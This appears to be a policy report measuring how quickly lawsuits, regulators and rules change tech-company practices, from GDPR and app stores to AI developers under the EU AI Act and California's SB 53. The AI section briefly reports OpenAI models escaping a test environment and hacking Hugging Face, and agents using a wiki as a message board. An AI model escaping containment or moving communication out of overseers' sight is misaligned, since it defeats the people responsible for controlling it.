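Phone apps changed less than websites. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in tracking by outside companies. The share of apps able to send data to Google's parent company rose from 85% in 2017 to 89% in 2020, while the share able to send data to Facebook fell from 43% to 38%. The researchers looked for tracking code inside apps, so they would have missed the change if an app kept the code but started using it only after the user agreed.

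### Whether the GDPR drove apps out

The largest claim of harm from the GDPR concerns apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, mainly because some successful apps would never be created. The German state of Baden-Württemberg funded part of the work.

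The study's weakness is its comparison group. The law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was based, so unaffected apps were hard to find. The study mostly compares the Play Store before and after May 2018, so any other change in the store at that time would look like an effect of the law.

According to a critique from the University of Oxford (2022), Apple's App Store lost 8% of its apps before the law took effect and 10% over the following quarters. The law applied to Apple's store too, so it is not a clean comparison either. But if compliance costs had driven a third of apps out of the Play Store, the App Store's losses should have accelerated more than slightly. Much of the Play Store's decline therefore probably had another cause.

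Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers are better evidence than the store totals that the law caused some exits, but they can't confirm that it removed a third of all apps. The survey also missed developers who had left the business.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. This rule offers a further check because it applied to only one of the two stores. Li and Tsai, in *Mobile Apps and Targeted Advertising*, found that the rule reduced average new downloads by 4% and led to fewer new apps, particularly from first-time developers.

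PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* describes a study by Kesler, who also worked on the Play Store research. Kesler found that apps hardly changed how they charged users but did change what data they collected. Apple's rule was narrower than the GDPR, so its effects should be smaller. Even so, the fall in new apps gives some support to the claim that privacy rules discourage newcomers. The other effects were small, which makes the loss of a third of existing apps look less plausible.

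### Lower commissions and app prices

Critics of the app stores often argue that lower commissions would make apps cheaper. Whether that happens depends partly on what each sale costs the developer:

*profit = units sold × (price × (1 − commission) − cost per unit)*

A game developer pays nothing to make another copy of a costume, so what it earns from selling costumes is a fixed share of the revenue. The price that earns the most at a 30% commission therefore also earns the most at 15%, and the developer keeps the savings from a lower commission. A music service pays royalties for each subscriber. If these come to €6 a month, the service must charge €8.57 to cover them at a 30% commission but only €7.06 at 15%, so a lower commission gives it a reason to cut its price.

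The main evidence on actual prices comes from Apple. In November 2025 it published a study it had commissioned from Analysis Group, whose earlier report Apple had used to defend its American link fee. Developers who took up Apple's lower European commissions kept or raised their prices on about nine in ten products. That fits the reasoning above, since many apps sell goods that cost nothing to copy. But the study covered only the months around the change, and prices could take longer to fall if lower fees first have to attract new competitors.

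A fee cut might also help consumers by leading to more apps. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) tested this on Shopify, whose software runs online shops. In August 2021 Shopify stopped charging commission on developers' revenue below $1 million. Developers added an average of 263 apps a month in the year before the change and 261 in the year after. The comparison has no control group, so a general slowdown in new apps could have hidden a positive effect. Shopify made the cut voluntarily, and the study did not measure prices.

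Letting developers send customers elsewhere to pay may lower prices more reliably than cutting the app store's commission, because developers then have to give customers a reason to leave the app. When Epic added its own payment option to *Fortnite* in 2020, it charged $7.99 for game currency that cost $9.99 through Apple. Epic was also seeking public support for its lawsuit, so other developers might offer smaller discounts.

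### Why obeyed orders can leave a market unchanged

The effect of a remedy on the whole market depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how they respond:

*change in market share = share of users reached × share of those users who switch*

A remedy that works well on the people who encounter it can still have a small average effect if few people do. For example, if a choice screen appears only on new phones, a third of people buy one in a given year, and 3% of those who see the screen switch, market share shifts by 1 percentage point. Showing the screen to everyone would shift it by 3 points.

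Akesson and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that Firefox use on Android rose by 33% to 68% among people who saw the screen, compared with 12% overall. They assumed that 36% of users buy a phone each year and did not know how many Samsung phones showed the screen. Their estimate is probably too high because they measured the 12% gain after more than a year, when more than 36% of users would have bought a new phone.

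Compliance checks measure only whether the firm did what the rule required. Google could pass any audit by showing a choice screen on every device the rule covers, even if more than nine in ten people continued to search with Google. The 2004 order on Microsoft's media player failed in this way. Microsoft charged the same price for Windows with or without the player, so computer makers had no reason to choose the version without it.

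A law can also reduce tracking even when many websites violate it. Crawler studies suggest that many websites ignore users' refusals to be tracked, but Miller and colleagues found that the same law had reduced tracking. A site that drops four of its 27 trackers but ignores refusals for the other 23 counts as a violation in a crawler study but as an improvement in Miller and colleagues' study.

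## The combined record of how often and how fast

Of the lawsuits, complaints and rules described so far, 22 have dates clear enough to combine. The table below measures time from the complaint, the lawsuit or the proposal of a new rule. If the date of a complaint is unclear, it uses the date the authority opened its investigation. "Rule" covers any law or regulation that applies to a whole class of companies, including the Digital Markets Act. The brackets give the years from the starting date to each change, or to 5 December 2026 if no change has come.

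| Practice and place | Route | Clock starts | Formal change | Working change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's single price, US | Government suit | Jan 1969 | Jun 1969 (0.4) | Jun 1969 (0.4) | Ended, suit dropped |
| AT&T's hold on local lines, US | Government suit | Nov 1974 | Jan 1984 (9.1) | Late 1986 (12.0) | Ended |
| Microsoft's browser rules, US | Government suit | May 1998 | Jul 2001 (3.1) | Jul 2001 (3.1) | Ended for computer makers |
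| Google's search defaults, US | Government suit | Oct 2020 | By Sep 2025 (4.9) | None (6.1) | Payments continue, both sides appealing |
| Meta's acquisitions, US | Government suit | Dec 2020 | None (6.0) | None (6.0) | Government lost and is appealing |
| Google's ad tools, US | Government suit | Jan 2023 | Dec 2025 (2.9) | None (3.9) | Conduct rules ordered |
| Google Shopping, EU | Regulator | Nov 2009 | Sep 2017 (7.9) | None (17.1) | New breach finding in July 2026 |
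| Google's Android contracts, EU | Regulator | Mar 2013 | Oct 2018 (5.6) | None (13.7) | Google's last appeal failed |
| Google's ad tools, EU | Regulator | Jun 2021 | Dec 2025 (4.5) | None (5.5) | Remedy undecided |
| Apple's payment rules, US | Private suit | Aug 2020 | Jan 2024 (3.4) | May 2025 (4.7) | Before the Supreme Court |
| Google's app store rules, US | Private suit | Aug 2020 | Oct 2025 (5.2) | Jul 2026 (5.9) | Rival stores available |
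| App store payments, South Korea | Rule | Mid-2020 | Dec 2021 (1.4) | None (6.4) | 26% fee remains |
| Apple and dating apps, Netherlands | Regulator | Apr 2019 | Jan 2022 (2.8) | None (7.7) | Regulator accepted a 27% fee |
| Apple's app store rules, EU | Rule | Dec 2020 | Mar 2024 (3.3) | Apr 2024 (3.3) | Rival stores open, payment terms disputed |
| Meta's personalised ads, EU | Regulator | May 2018 | Apr 2023 (4.9) | Jan 2026 (7.7) | New choice disputed |
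| Facebook's face recognition, Illinois | Private suit | Apr 2015 | Sep 2019 (4.4) | Sep 2019 (4.4) | Photo tagging ended, other uses returned |
| YouTube's children's data, US | Regulator | Apr 2018 | Jan 2020 (1.7) | Jan 2020 (1.7) | In force |
| Mobile phone numbers, US | Rule | Jul 1995 | Nov 2003 (8.3) | Nov 2003 (8.3) | In force |
| Microsoft's server protocols, EU | Regulator | Dec 1998 | By Dec 2005 (7.0) | Oct 2007 (8.9) | Ended |
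| Phone chargers, EU | Rule | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 (2.0) | Sep 2023 (2.0) | In force |
| WhatsApp messaging, EU | Rule | Dec 2020 | Mar 2024 (3.3) | Nov 2025 (4.9) | Two small services connected |
| iPhone functions, EU | Rule | Dec 2020 | By Dec 2025 (5.0) | By Dec 2025 (5.0) | At least four of nine features open |

### Disputed entries

Several entries depend on the starting date. The Android period starts in March 2013, when FairSearch, a group that included rivals of Google, complained to the European Commission. Starting it when the Commission opened proceedings two years later would cut the time to a formal change from 5.6 years to 3.5. The phone number period starts with the FCC's proposal, a year before its order. The charger period starts with the 2021 bill, although manufacturers had signed a voluntary pledge in 2009. Counting from the pledge would make the charger change the slowest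 in the table, at 14.3 years, instead of one of the fastest.

The table leaves out Meta's change of terms in May 2018 because no authority had yet acted on noyb's complaint. It uses Meta's next change, in April 2023, which followed the Irish decision.

IBM counts as a success, although it may have separated its prices for commercial reasons. Microsoft also counts because computer makers gained a real choice, although it came too late for Netscape. For AT&T, the change in practice dates from late 1986, when most customers had equal access to rival long-distance carriers, rather than from the breakup.

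Google's search defaults do not count as a working change because rivals still have to outbid Google for them. In October 2026 a group of states asked the appeals court to ban Google from paying for defaults, arguing that it would otherwise stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

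People also disagree about the American ruling on Google's ad tools. The Department of Justice (2026) called it "a significant victory" and pointed out that Google's ad exchange must now send real-time bids to rival ad servers. Sandeep Vaheesan objects in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the judge left Google with the means it had used to break the law. His organisation, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs in favour of a breakup. Montoya notes that the judge also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation and exempted DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. The order is three months old, so the table lists no working change yet.

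The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in the Android case on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). The ruling confirmed that Google had broken the law, but manufacturers that leave out Google's search app still give up money, so the table records no working change for this case either.

Five entries in the working column depend on a generous reading. Apple's European terms and Google's American terms count because rival app stores opened, despite disputes over fees and obstacles. WhatsApp counts because of two start-ups. The iPhone functions count although fewer than half of the nine features are confirmed, and Meta's new advertising option counts although BEUC argues that it is not a free choice.

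### The survival calculation

Fourteen practices have reached working change, and the median time among them is 4.8 years, but that figure ignores the eight censored cases, including one that has lasted 17 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method of survival analysis, uses all 22:

*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , with one factor for each time up to t at which a practice ended*

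Here S(t) is the estimated share of challenged practices that last more than t years, d is the number that ended at a given time, and n is the number still unresolved just before that time. A censored case counts in n until its last known date and then drops out.

For working change, IBM comes first at 0.4 years, so S = 1 − 1/22 = 0.955. By 3.3 years five practices have ended and S is 17/22, or 0.773. The American case on Google's ad tools drops out at 3.9 years because that is all the time it has had. Facebook's face recognition is therefore one of only 16 unresolved cases when it ends at 4.4 years, and S becomes 0.773 × 15/16 = 0.724. The remaining steps work the same way:

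| Years | Practice that ended | n | S(t) | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | IBM's single price | 22 | 0.955 | 5% |
| 1.7 | YouTube's children's data | 21 | 0.909 | 9% |
| 2.0 | Phone chargers | 20 | 0.864 | 14% |
| 3.1 | Microsoft's browser rules | 19 | 0.818 | 18% |
| 3.3 | Apple's app store rules, EU | 18 | 0.773 | 23% |
| 4.4 | Facebook's face recognition | 16 | 0.724 | 28% |
| 4.7 | Apple's payment rules, US | 15 | 0.676 | 32% |
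| 4.9 | WhatsApp messaging | 14 | 0.628 | 37% |
| 5.0 | iPhone functions | 13 | 0.580 | 42% |
| 5.9 | Google's app store rules, US | 11 | 0.527 | 47% |
| 7.7 | Meta's personalised ads | 7 | 0.452 | 55% |
| 8.3 | Mobile phone numbers | 5 | 0.361 | 64% |
| 8.9 | Microsoft's server protocols | 4 | 0.271 | 73% |
| 12.0 | AT&T's hold on local lines | 3 | 0.181 | 82% |

The Dutch dating app case drops out at 7.7 years, the same time at which Meta's advertising practice ended, so by convention it still counts in n at that step.

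Formal change is simpler to calculate because no case drops out before six years. Fifteen of the 22 firms had changed their rules or products within five years, so S(5) = 7/22 = 0.318. Meta's acquisitions drop out at 6.0 years, and all four practices left after that changed by 9.1 years, so the formula gives 100% after ten years. That is an artefact of the small sample, since Meta may never have to change anything, in which case the figure is 95%.

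| | Formal change | Working change |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 18% | 14% |
| Within five years | 68% | 42% |
| Within ten years | 95–100% | 73% |
| Median time | 4.4 years | 7.7 years |

The charger falls exactly on the two-year limit, and the iPhone functions fall exactly on the five-year limit. If each had arrived a month later, the two-year figure for working change would be 9% and the five-year figure would be 37%.

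The 95% confidence interval for working change is about 21% to 63% within five years and about 49% to 97% within ten years. Both intervals assume that the 22 cases are independent, which they are not.

In eight of the table's 14 successful cases, the firm's first formal change worked at once or within about a month. In the other six, a working change followed within three years of the formal one. Four other practices have gone almost five years or longer since a formal change without a working one: Google Shopping, Google's Android contracts, and the Korean and Dutch app store rules. No firm in the table has moved from a formal to a working change after more than three years. A forecaster should therefore be more pessimistic about a remedy that has not worked by then, unless the authority issues a new order or a heavier penalty.

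### Routes and types of remedy

| Group | Cases | Formal change so far | Working change so far | Working change within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By route** | | | | |
| Government suits | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Private suits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Regulators' decisions | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Rules | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **By type of remedy** | | | | |
| Sell part of the business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change terms or conduct | 14 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
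| Make products work with rivals | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| No remedy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rules seem to work faster than regulators' decisions, with four successes in six within five years compared with one in seven. If the two routes were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The comparison also depends heavily on the Digital Markets Act, which accounts for three of the four quick successes, all of them among the five generous entries. If those three are not counted as successes, rules have one quick success in six, hardly better than the regulators' record.

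The starting dates also make some routes look faster. The clock for a government suit starts at filing, which may follow years of investigation, while the clock for a rule starts at the proposal, before the company has to comply.

Three private suits are too few to support any conclusion about that route. The plaintiffs had strong claims and money at stake, and nobody has counted the private suits that failed. The single breakup also cannot show how well breakups work, only how rarely governments win them. Governments sought a breakup in seven of these cases and won it in one, with the European case on Google's ad tools still undecided.

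The record for making products work with rivals is five in five, partly because of which cases were counted. Google's search data and Android's functions for AI assistants belong in the same group, but rivals cannot use either yet. Including them lowers the record to five in seven.

### Moving the doubtful cases

The next table repeats the calculation for working change under different assumptions. The six added cases are the two European orders on Google, one on search data and one on Android, Japan's and the UK's app store rules, Facebook's face recognition in the EU, and its sharing of user data in the US. Of the six, only the European face recognition case reached a working change.

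| Assumption | Two years | Five years | Ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 14% | 42% | 73% | 7.7 years |
| IBM left out | 10% | 39% | 72% | 7.7 years |
| Charger clock starts in 2009 | 9% | 37% | 67% | 8.3 years |
| Six more cases added | 14% | 38% | 67% | 8.3 years |
| Only cases begun since 2009 | 12% | 43% | 63% | 5.9 years |
| Five generous entries count as unresolved | 14% | 28% | 55% | 8.9 years |
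| Unresolved practices never end | 14% | 41% | 59% | 7.7 years |
| Both of the last two | 14% | 27% | 36% | Not reached |

The two-year figure is low under every assumption. The five-year figure stays near 40% but falls below 30% if the generous entries are wrong. The ten-year figure ranges from 36% to 73%, so it is much less certain.

The long-term estimate is weak because only five cases remain in the calculation after eight years: AT&T, mobile phone numbers, Microsoft's protocols, Google Shopping and Google's Android contracts. Of these, only the three that began before 2000 have ended. The ten-year figure is therefore right only if today's disputes end the way the older ones did.

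The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an unresolved case is as likely to end in a given future year as any other case that has lasted equally long. That is doubtful here. Cases often stay unresolved because the practice is valuable enough to defend for years, as with Google's default payments. Assuming that unresolved practices never end is too strict, but it gives a lower bound on how often regulation reverses them.

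Estimates for formal change depend less on which cases are counted and how they are dated. Leaving out IBM raises the median slightly, to 4.5 years. Counting Meta's 2018 change lowers it to 3.4 years, and measuring the Android case from 2015 lowers it to 3.5 years.

The European evaluation of antitrust remedies, which rated 42% of them fully effective, provides a rough outside check. The table shows working changes in 14 of 22 practices, or 64%, but that count includes partial results such as the WhatsApp connections. If the five entries counted generously are treated as unresolved, the total falls to nine, or 41%. This is close to the evaluation's figure, although its cases come mostly from other industries and the Microsoft protocols appear in both sets.

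The cases also seem typical in speed, though famous cases may be harder to win than ordinary ones. The four European antitrust decisions against Google and Microsoft in the table took an average of 5.6 years from their start dates. Steppe and colleagues found a median of 5.71 years for dominance cases that ended in a prohibition without a settlement or the firm's cooperation.

### How the sample is biased

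Famous cases are overrepresented because researchers and journalists write about them. Recent cases mostly become famous when a rich company fights hard, which makes the record look slower and less successful than ordinary enforcement. Among older cases, the bias can have the opposite effect. People remember the suit that broke up AT&T better than the 1949 suit that failed to separate it from Western Electric. The table omits the 1949 suit, and including it would lower the ten-year figure.

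The table also omits practices that nobody challenged. Its percentages answer how often a practice ends after a challenge, while the chance that it ends through regulation at all is smaller:

*chance of ending = chance of a challenge × chance of ending once challenged*

The 42% success rate within five years covers only practices that authorities challenged, so it overstates how often regulation ends profitable practices. If authorities challenged one such practice in three, regulation would have ended only 14% of all of them in that time. No one has a list of unchallenged practices from which to calculate the real proportion. The five years also exclude the time before a challenge, which was more than a decade for Google's default payments.

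Some firms change course before anyone files a case, and counts of regulatory successes rarely include these changes. The cookie banners that companies fixed after noyb sent them draft complaints are an exception, because noyb kept a record. A final order can also obscure concessions made during a lawsuit. According to the Department of Justice, Google's executives repeatedly offered new pledges while testifying about remedies for its ad tools, and Google improved its offer again after the trial. Leaving out these concessions makes regulation look less effective than it is, especially against practices that firms can easily give up.

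Regulators prefer cases they expect to win, which also raises the success rate. The effect is probably stronger for formal change than for working change, because a regulator can judge the strength of its legal case better than it can predict how a company will comply.

The calculation also cannot separate practices that regulation ended from those that would have ended anyway. Apple had already moved some iPads to USB-C before the charger law, and phones weakened Microsoft's position independently of any court ruling. To correct for this, researchers would need to track similar practices that no authority challenged and subtract the share that ended on their own. Without that correction, the table overstates how much of the change came from regulation.

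Finally, the cases are not independent, because 17 of the 22 involve Google, Apple or Meta (counting the Korean case under Apple), and each company takes a similar approach to different regulators. Two of Google's seven cases have reached a working change, compared with all five cases against IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and the mobile carriers. Links between cases make the estimates less certain, though they don't necessarily push them up or down. If the correlation between two outcomes at the same company were 0.3, the 22 cases would carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the interval for working change within five years would widen from 21–63% to about 11–73%.

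## Limits already placed on AI developers

The 22 disputes in the combined record mostly concerned practices that had earned money for years. AI products are younger, and governments have already limited several of them, often within weeks. Most of these limits covered one feature or one source of data, but in June 2026 the US government took a leading model off the market in a single day.

### Features and data

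The table covers seven disputes over product limits and counts the days from the first official step, complaint or lawsuit to the main change.

| Practice | Trigger | Main change | Days | What the company gave up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's plan to train AI on European posts | Complaints, 6 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 | 8 | Use of the posts for 347 days | Training began in May 2025 |
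| Grok's editing of photos of real people | Indian government notice, 2 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 12 | Edits showing people in revealing clothes | Reporters could still get such images in February |
| ChatGPT's handling of Italians' data | Regulator's order, 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 | Four weeks of service, and sign-up without an age check | Service returned with the changes |
| Meta's ban on rival chatbots on WhatsApp, Italy | Interim proceedings, late November 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | About 50 | The ban, for Italian phone numbers | Meta introduced a fee |
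| Anthropic's library of pirated books | Lawsuit, 19 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 382 | $1.5 billion and the pirated copies | Anthropic kept its models |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | 25 November 2025 | 399 | Open-ended chat for users under 18 | No known return |
| Clearview AI's face database, Europe | Complaints, 27 May 2021 | None by October 2025 | Over 1,600 | Nothing | Clearview kept the database |

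The median time to a change by an AI developer is about 50 days, compared with 4.4 years for a formal change in the combined record. That gap probably exaggerates how compliant AI developers are, because complaints that produce no result seldom make the news. Several of the changes were also temporary or incomplete.

Meta planned to start training its AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators, and Meta paused the plan eight days later at the Irish regulator's request. In December, Europe's privacy regulators jointly advised that a developer could sometimes train on personal data without consent. Meta started training the following May, after a German court refused to stop it, and provided a form for people who objected. The pause delayed training, but Meta lost little data because the older posts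 were still available.

X made a more lasting concession in 2024. In August, Ireland's regulator took it to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Within days, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August. It made the promise permanent in September, but only for those posts.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in pictures. India's government demanded a fix on 2 January. A week later X allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in Grok's replies, which reduced the number of images but turned the feature into a paid extra. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters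 who tested Grok in early February still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the people pictured had not agreed.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an amendment to EU law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

### Italy and ChatGPT

An emergency order can work much faster than an ordinary investigation, as the Italian case shows. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Eleven days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Chan (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after meeting the regulator's conditions, which were due by the end of that month.

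OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The privacy association IAPP noted that it was unclear how OpenAI had answered the regulator's doubts about its legal basis for using the data. OpenAI thus kept its training method and made only the changes that were easy for it to make.

The regulator continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. PPC Land reports that the court held Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI. The court did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). The emergency order changed the product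 in four weeks, while the full case took three years and ended without a penalty.

### Lawsuits, deletion and a company that refused

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. A mother in Florida sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families also sued, and in September 2025 the FTC demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, and sixteen days later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, though no authority had ordered it to. The company said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it kept most of its business.

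Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, had more at stake in its dispute with authors. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal but that building a library of pirated ones was not. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so with about 480,000 works in the class, Anthropic faced between $360 million and $72 billion.

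Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The payment per work is four times the legal minimum, whereas Facebook's face recognition settlement in Illinois was 9% of the minimum in that case. But Anthropic did not have to delete any model, and the ruling on bought books left it a legal way to continue. It also raised $13 billion from investors that week.

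An order to delete a model would harm a developer more than an order to delete files. The FTC has issued a few orders to delete models, including one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition software on its customers' pictures. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the software. By then it had renamed itself Paravision and replaced the software with a new model that, by its account, did not use those pictures.

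Clearview AI is the clearest exception to the pattern of quick concessions. It sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from billions of photos it copied from the web. Regulators in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total and ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it, and it has no offices or assets in Europe for regulators to seize. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint because the fines had not worked. In the US, where courts could enforce rulings against it, Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit in under two years and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies.

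Clearview also had more to lose than the other companies in the table because its database is its whole product. OpenAI could add an age check without weakening ChatGPT. Facebook likewise gave up photo tagging sooner than personalised advertising.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, which left its own Meta AI as the only one on the service. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots. Italy's competition authority opened interim proceedings in November and ordered Meta in December to suspend the ban while it investigated. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

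It then announced a charge of about €0.06 for each message a chatbot sends to an Italian user. A user who received 20 answers a day would cost the developer about €36 a month, more than a standard chatbot subscription. Apple had responded similarly when courts and regulators struck down its payment rules.

In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals across Europe for a year, also for a fee. The European Commission had opened its own proceedings for an interim order and was still pursuing one in late April, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Italian order was fast for competition law, but it did not set the price.

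### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the broadest law that binds AI developers. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and during the negotiations lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. These can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how each new model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

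The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Cornelißen (2026) lists them by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving false answers or refusing access to a model.

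Before issuing an order, the Commission will usually hold talks in which the developer can offer commitments that then become binding. The developer writes the first draft of these commitments, as companies do in commitment decisions under competition law.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

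In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

In September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about another case, in which the company's agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A Commission spokesperson refused to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires developers to report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it. The spokesperson also noted that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a power it had not publicly used by then.

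Limited staff may slow enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is few people to test models from dozens of companies, though the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

So far, developers have mostly responded with paperwork. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large developers signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The law also requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, and OpenAI has extended its markings to audio.

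EU lawmakers have also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. They delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. Governments were behind too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement. Lawmakers can postpone a deadline set in a statute, though this is harder than for a regulator to postpone one it set itself.

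### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (National Law Review), which is less than OpenAI's average hourly revenue in 2025.

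Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Legislators then weakened SB 53 as well. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped mandatory independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

California's SB 53 failed its first major test. It did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because developers generally have to report losing control of a model only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind after the break-in, or it may have preferred to help write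 amendments it could no longer prevent.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a separate complaint that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. The group said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of violation is easy to check because the assessments are supposed to be public.

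California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over its safety claims and its models, and no court has yet decided the case.

Most large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law's main effect was to make voluntary promises enforceable. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence before stricter rules, and credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Gathering evidence is a sensible use of a first law, but it works only if the government learns of incidents, and the most important incident of the year fell outside the law's definition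 of one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office to oversee them, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made it the first American law to set a general limit on which models a company may release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to remove the ban.

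The federal government has tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

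### Models taken off the market

Four cases come closest to core limits on training or releasing models:

| Limit | Start | End | Days | Effect on release | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 | All customers lost access | None |
| US request on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 12 | About 20 approved partners only | None |
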